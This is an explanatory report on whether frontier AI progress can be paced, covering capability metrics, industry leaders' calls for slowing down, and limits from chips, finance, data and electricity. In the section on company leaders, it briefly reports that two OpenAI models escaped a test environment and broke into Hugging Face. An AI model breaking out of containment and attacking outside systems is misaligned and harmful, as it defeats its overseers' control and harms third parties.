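# Can AI development be kept at a steady pace?

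## What steady AI development means

Steady artificial intelligence (AI) development is the idea that frontier models should improve at a pace that their makers can sustain, that safety work can match, and that someone can slow when safety work falls behind. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that build them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build close rivals. For several years, most of the people who wanted to slow this work were outside the companies. In the summer of 2026, many of the companies' leaders began to ask for the means to slow it, under the name "pacing the frontier."

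### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers inside a computer program. Developers start with pre-training, in which the program predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly after each bad prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. Developers also train for alignment, meaning behavior that matches what they intend. OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research behind it. Since September 2024, the leading models have also been "reasoning models," which work through a problem at length before answering.

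AI development depends on compute, the chips and computing work that companies use to train, study and run models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute has grown because companies run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better chips. The cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year.

Chips are only part of it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's overall capability as a product:

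effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is a better algorithm or design that gets more out of the same chips. For example, if training compute grew fivefold in a year and better methods doubled what each unit achieved, effective compute would grow tenfold. Finding multipliers takes work from researchers and compute to test their ideas. AI models now do a growing share of that work, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then speeds up the next round.

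The pace of AI development is how much frontier capability rises per unit of time. It depends on chips, ideas and labor together. A limit on one of them slows progress only to the extent that the others cannot make up for it.

### Three senses of "sustainable"

People who ask whether this pace is sustainable may have quite different worries.

On one view, AI development can slow without anyone deciding to slow it, because progress lasts only while chips, money, electricity and public consent hold out. Anton Leicht called this "homeostatic" progress in his AI policy newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. In his account, faster progress brings more strain inside organizations, harder choices about where compute goes, and more public backlash, which slow it down again.

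In another sense, progress is sustainable if society's defenses and the work on making models safe keep up with what the models can do. Ample supply does not ensure this and may make it harder.

The remaining sense is control, or whether anyone can slow development when protection falls behind. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, similarly separates "capability restraint," the ability to hold back, from "safety progress" and "risk evaluation." A developer could be good at finding dangers and still have no way to stop, because its rivals would carry on.

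AI development can be steady in one sense but not in another. A chip shortage would slow AI without giving anyone control over its pace, and the shortage could end at an inconvenient moment. A government with full power to slow frontier development might not use it. If safety research advanced fast enough, nobody would need that power.

### How fast, and how steadily?

The simplest way to measure pace is by inputs. Epoch AI estimates, in an update dated November 5, 2026, that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold in all. This measure is an incomplete guide to capability because it leaves out the compute multipliers, and a six-year average can hide faster and slower stretches.

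The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what comes out. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI, into one number. Two models fix the scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The approach resembles the statistics behind school examinations. For a companion index that uses only math questions, Epoch AI gives the formula in full. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

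σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Analysts then look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 6 points a year among older models and has risen 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. The rate has been nearly constant in the newer period. The best score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped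 the index for about a year, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

So the public frontier sped up once and then kept its new speed, at least on this index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each curve, fitted to earlier data, predicted later results. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. The best description was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration,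 though it had little data from before the change. The other three rely heavily on programming and math, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Companies were aiming their training at that kind of problem, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it looks.

The ECI has other limitations. Its units are somewhat like IQ points, in that a rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, a spread equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate. A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software version, 164 to 167. Finally, a high score does not mean that a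 model does office work well. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of tasks models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, has the model try each task six times, and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish much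 faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave shorter doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

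Then the test began to run out of hard tasks. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update that uses much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays from the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as METR found in 2025.

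METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but the analysis did not test for this.

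The time horizon mostly leaves out judgment and context. The core tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. METR's November update added more open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

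All these figures come from public models, but the frontier includes models that no outsider can test. The best evidence from inside one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra reports that METR found capability at Anthropic, measured on an internal version of the ECI, rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Public scores are consistent with a speed-up at Anthropic, whose best released model gained 12.6 ECI points in the eleven months to September 2025 and 15.6 in the next eight months. Part of this gain was catching up,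 since the company went from three points behind GPT-5 to the top of the index. One developer can accelerate this way while the frontier as a whole stays on its trend.

### Pausing, pacing and scaling in stages

A pause is a temporary halt to training or improving frontier models. Pacing means deliberately choosing how fast capability advances, with or without a halt. Under staged scaling, a developer moves to more capable models in steps, and takes each step only after meeting stated safety conditions. Staged scaling sets no timetable, so a developer can take the next step as soon as it meets the conditions.

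Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees a pause as a likely blunder, because development might resume later from a worse position. He compares pacing to "flattening the curve," and separates it from safety law. Someone could oppose nearly all safety rules and still want a slower frontier, since it gives defenders and legislators time to react. His complaint is that hardly anyone who favors pacing has explained how it would work. He sets out three types:

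- Input limits hold progress back by reducing the resources, above all compute, that go into improving AI.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they develop further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period.

Leicht thinks that pacing will last only if governments combine all three types in sequence. The types fail in different ways. An input limit is easy to measure, but developers can get around it with better algorithms. A speed limit targets what people worry about, so it needs a reliable measure of capability. Experience with the ECI and the time horizon suggests that such a measure will be hard to produce.

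### From outside critics to company leaders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the developers did not stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that slowing down made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

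In a report on June 4, 2026, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. It said the major developers and governments, particularly those of the United States and China, would have to stop together, under a system that others could verify.

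The following month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 28, after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require. The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

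The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signers "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay on the statement, goes further, arguing that most signers want AI to move at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to extreme speed. This does not describe every signer. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature of a "deadly race" and called for coordination to slow it. Sutskever supported the tools but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

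In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for an actual slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He cited the acceleration he had seen since about that summer and the Hugging Face attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

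On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Eli Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI's future, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In his view, the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

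## Chips and money

Training compute for frontier models can keep growing fivefold a year only while chip factories, data centers and investors keep up. By late 2026, chip sales were growing more slowly than the largest training runs, and the biggest data center builders were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Public measures of AI progress did not yet show a slowdown.

### The 2024 forecast

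In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The study covered four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall," a limit on training speed that holds however many chips a developer has. For electricity and chips, the researchers projected supply from the expansion plans of utilities and manufacturers, then assumed that one developer could get 10% to 40% of it for a single training run lasting two to nine months. They expressed each limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

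| Constraint | What limits the run | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power for data centers spread across the United States | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | Usable text, images, video and audio | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Steps that must happen one after another | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

The latency wall exists because a model trains on data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the whole model before the next one starts. More chips allow bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, making batches bigger improves training little. Larger models also need more batches, so beyond some model size a training run cannot finish in a reasonable time.

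The study concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electricity would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The study did not try to determine whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Two years later, the forecast looks about right. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2×10²⁹ FLOP requires a 400-fold increase, which would take 3.7 years at fivefold growth a year, until early 2029. But companies now disclose little about their training runs, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is based mostly on older models.

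*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also found no single obstacle likely to end the trend before 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

Growth in chip supply has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory, one of the two bottlenecks in the 2024 study, rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63%.

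### Why bigger budgets take longer to spend

In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow even if investors could afford more, because each larger budget requires something that takes longer to build.

| Budget for compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
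| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A developer that needs a few hundred chips can reserve them from a cloud company within days. If it needs tens of thousands, it usually buys them and waits months for delivery. For hundreds of thousands, it needs a new building. Beyond that, existing factories cannot make enough chips. Equipment to expand a factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

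Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund one step and see what the resulting product earns before deciding on the next, and longer lead times delay that evidence. In 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lead times delay this until about 2035.

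The newsletter listed several good objections at the time. xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. A builder can apply for permits before it has funding, and investors might commit money without waiting for returns. The effect could be half as large as estimated.

So far, the leading developers have exceeded this forecast. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Investors did commit early, and developers also got around construction delays by renting what others had already built. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Developers can rent on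 that scale only while others have chips to spare.

### When one training run would need every chip

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Frontier developers' compute can therefore grow faster than the chip supply for a while if they take a larger share of it.

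The same arithmetic applies to a single training run. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's compute 2.5-fold, the share after *t* years is

share = 2.5% × (5 ÷ 2.5)ᵗ = 2.5% × 2ᵗ

The share doubles every year from 2.5% in September 2025, when the report came out. It reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030, then 100% after 5.3 years, around the start of 2031.

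In practice the limit would come sooner, because no company could get every chip. The 2024 study's rough guess was that the best-supplied company might hold a third of AI data-center capacity and use 80% of that for one run, or about 26% of the total. A run would reach that share in early 2029.

These dates depend heavily on the growth rates. The 2.5-fold figure is for new chips sold each quarter. The total stock of chips grows at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some years, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. The 90% range for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold.

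| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in world compute | One run needs 26% | One run needs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | Early 2029 | Start of 2031 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | Spring 2030 | Late 2032 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2033 |

The table assumes that training runs stay the same length. A longer run gets more computing out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. Extending them to nine months would multiply compute by 4.5, which is less than one year of growth at the current rate.

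Once a developer has the largest share of the world's chips it can get, its training runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If that supply grows 2.5-fold a year, training runs would double in size every nine months instead of every five. For the leading developers' compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that point, world spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

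Spending might instead level off. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is therefore roughly a 1.7-fold rise in spending multiplied by a 1.5-fold improvement in computing power per dollar. If spending stayed flat while chips kept improving at this rate, the world's stock of compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, then settle toward 1.5-fold annual growth. A hundredfold increase takes more than eleven years at that rate, compared with less than three at fivefold annual growth.

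Chip supply is the main reason to expect AI development to slow after about 2028. By then, AI developers' share of the world's chips would be nearing its limit, and a leading-edge factory has to be under way by about 2026 to supply chips in 2030. Progress would slow rather than stop, because chips would keep improving and better algorithms, many of them now found with AI's help, could make up for some of the missing compute.

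### Running out of text

A larger model needs more training data to make good use of its compute. The datasets for frontier language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates that the stock of public text written by people contains between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens (word fragments), and that developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027.

Developers could also train on images, video and audio, which might enlarge the stock of data tenfold. If data use grows 2.7-fold a year, the larger stock would last another 2.3 years, to about the end of the decade. But it is unclear how much language models learn from video, and models have been worse at answering simple questions about pictures than about text.

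The other alternative is synthetic data, which AI models generate. This works best in fields such as programming, where a computer can test a model's attempts and keep the successful ones as training material. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which it generated trillions of tokens for its own training. Generating the data takes extra compute, so a shortage of data partly becomes a shortage of chips.

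A model may be unable to generate synthetic examples of abilities far from what it has already learned. Synthetic data is also harder to produce in fields where nobody can easily check an answer. So running out of text may not stop progress overall, but could tilt it further toward programming and mathematics, where models are already improving fastest.

### Who pays

Five large technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026).

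The companies used to pay for this out of their earnings, but that has become difficult. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened a quarter earlier.

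Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. Epoch AI's trend lines showed it turning negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. It was already negative at both companies by October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026).

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be very profitable. If it buys $60 billion of servers that last six years, for example, it spends the cash at once but records a cost of $10 billion a year in its accounts. All five companies were profitable in June, but they now need outside money to keep expanding. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

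The five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by 凤凰网. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, and a little under half of that is for data-center leases that have not yet begun and run for up to 30 years. The total combines spending due soon with spending due much later, and it includes some unrelated items, such as consumer hardware at Meta. It excludes the companies' existing leases and debts.

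Anthropic's finances are more stretched. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases and expects another $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

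A young company can make promises on this scale because larger companies guarantee some of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's data centers and chips. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the loans. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The rate is higher partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

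Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but The Information says capital has replaced chips as the main bottleneck in the cloud business, with each gigawatt of data centers costing as much as $50 billion. The Anthropic deals support Epoch AI's view for the next year or two, since lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. The deals are not evidence of how lenders would behave after a large default.

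### If the money stopped

A sudden loss of funding would affect AI development in stages. Most data centers already under construction would still open, because their builders raise much of the money in advance, so the world's compute would keep growing for a year or two. Chipmakers would lose orders immediately and postpone new factories, which would cause a chip shortage several years later, perhaps after investors had regained confidence.

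Frontier research could slow much sooner. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while a training run earns nothing until the new model is on sale. A developer short of cash therefore has a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, which it can do far faster than anyone can build a data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025. The pace of frontier AI could fall even as the number of chips rose, and it could pick up again quickly when funding returned.

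Without a shock, long-term commitments push companies to keep developing AI. Anthropic owes its lease payments whether or not it trains a better model. If it alone stopped frontier training, it would save little on chips and might lose customers to rivals with newer models. If it went bankrupt, the chips would still be available, since Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for their sale.

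The pressure would probably be weaker if all the leading developers slowed together, because no rival would be pulling ahead. They could also use the freed chips to serve more customers with existing models, provided there were enough customers.

### Will revenue cover the spending?

One reason for optimism is how fast revenue has grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Even at its slower growth rate of 47% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would multiply 4.7 times in a year. Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of revenue. If its $895 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, and its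 annualized revenue is already $68 billion.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens AI services process has grown about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The comparison is rough, because a token from a small model costs much less to produce than one from a large model. Rental prices are better evidence. An hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, which would be unlikely if there were a surplus of chips.

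The pessimistic case is that revenue could fall short of bills that are already fixed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's quarterly growth rate fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters. If it kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, which is less than the $90 billion in the illustration above, even before paying any staff. That is a harsh assumption, but the company's history is too short to rule it out.

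Competition adds to the problem. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, a new chip at the end of a five-year lease will do about seven times as much work per dollar as the leased one. A rival that buys later can charge less, while the earlier buyer still owes the old price. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the spending to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows heavily for an asset and fails if the asset earns too little or borrowing becomes more expensive.

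The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. All generative AI was earning close to $200 billion a year in August, about a quarter of what five companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Some of that infrastructure supports older businesses such as advertising, and most of it will last several years, so the two figures need not match. But the companies depend on one another, so trouble at one could spread to its suppliers and lenders. For example, Google sells chips for Anthropic's use and guarantees part of the rent on Anthropic's data centers, while Google's parent has negative free cash flow.

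The optimists have the better evidence for 2027, given the rental prices and the size of Anthropic's loss. There is little evidence either way for the 2030s, when many of the payments fall due. Slower progress at the frontier would not necessarily cause a default. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, as more people and businesses adopted existing ones.

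## Electricity, water and local consent

AI chips are useful only where there is enough electricity to run them. By late 2026, each of the three largest AI data centers could draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average, and dozens of American towns had voted to restrict or ban such sites. Neither the demand for power nor local opposition is likely to stop AI progress. Power shortages probably slow it, and they push builders toward private gas plants and more welcoming places.

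### From chip to grid

An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and turns nearly all of it into heat. Data centers pack these chips tightly into racks with the processors and cables that connect them. The International Energy Agency's 2026 study *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Servers take about 60% of a typical data center's electricity, and storage and networking about 5% each, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Cooling takes between 7% and 30%, depending on how efficient the site is.

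Analysts usually rank AI data centers by "IT power," which is what the computing equipment can draw, without the cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 946 megawatts (MW) for Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center. Megawatts measure a rate, so the energy used in a year depends on how long the equipment runs. At full power all year, it would use

946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million megawatt-hours = 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh)

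If cooling took 7% of the site's total, the site would need 8.9 TWh a year. Chips do not run at full power all the time, and at an average load of 80% the site would need 7.1 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so the site would account for about 1/4,000 of world use.

The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On December 6, TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* (2026) put the Colossus 2 data center at 1,246 MW and reported Elon Musk's prediction that its capacity would double in about 30 days.

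Power grows more slowly than compute because chips improve. In a 2025 white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI related the two for training runs:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year while chips do 40% more computing per unit of energy and training runs last 15% longer, the power needed for a run grows 2.8-fold (4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15)). Historically, it grew 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW), at least four times the IT power of Colossus 2 in autumn 2026. Epoch AI did not establish that anyone could supply that much.

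### How much electricity AI uses

Data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to NS Energy's report on the IEA's first major study of the subject. The IEA has since updated its 2030 projection twice.

| IEA publication | Recent use by all data centers | Projected use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |
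| November 2026 | About 500 TWh | About 1,000 TWh |

The newest projection comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes it to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. The projection has risen by only 6% in 19 months, while companies greatly increased their spending on data centers. The IEA explained in April that shortages of equipment and grid connections had made faster growth less likely before 2030. It saw a greater chance of growth exceeding its projection after that.

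Much of this electricity is used to store files, run websites and process payments rather than for AI, so the IEA counts AI-focused data centers separately. Their electricity use rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that the IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their use to 465 TWh by 2030. That implies they used about 155 TWh in 2025, a third of the total, and would account for roughly two-thirds of the growth. The split is approximate because the IEA classifies whole data centers rather than the tasks they run, and ordinary data centers also run some AI.

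Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

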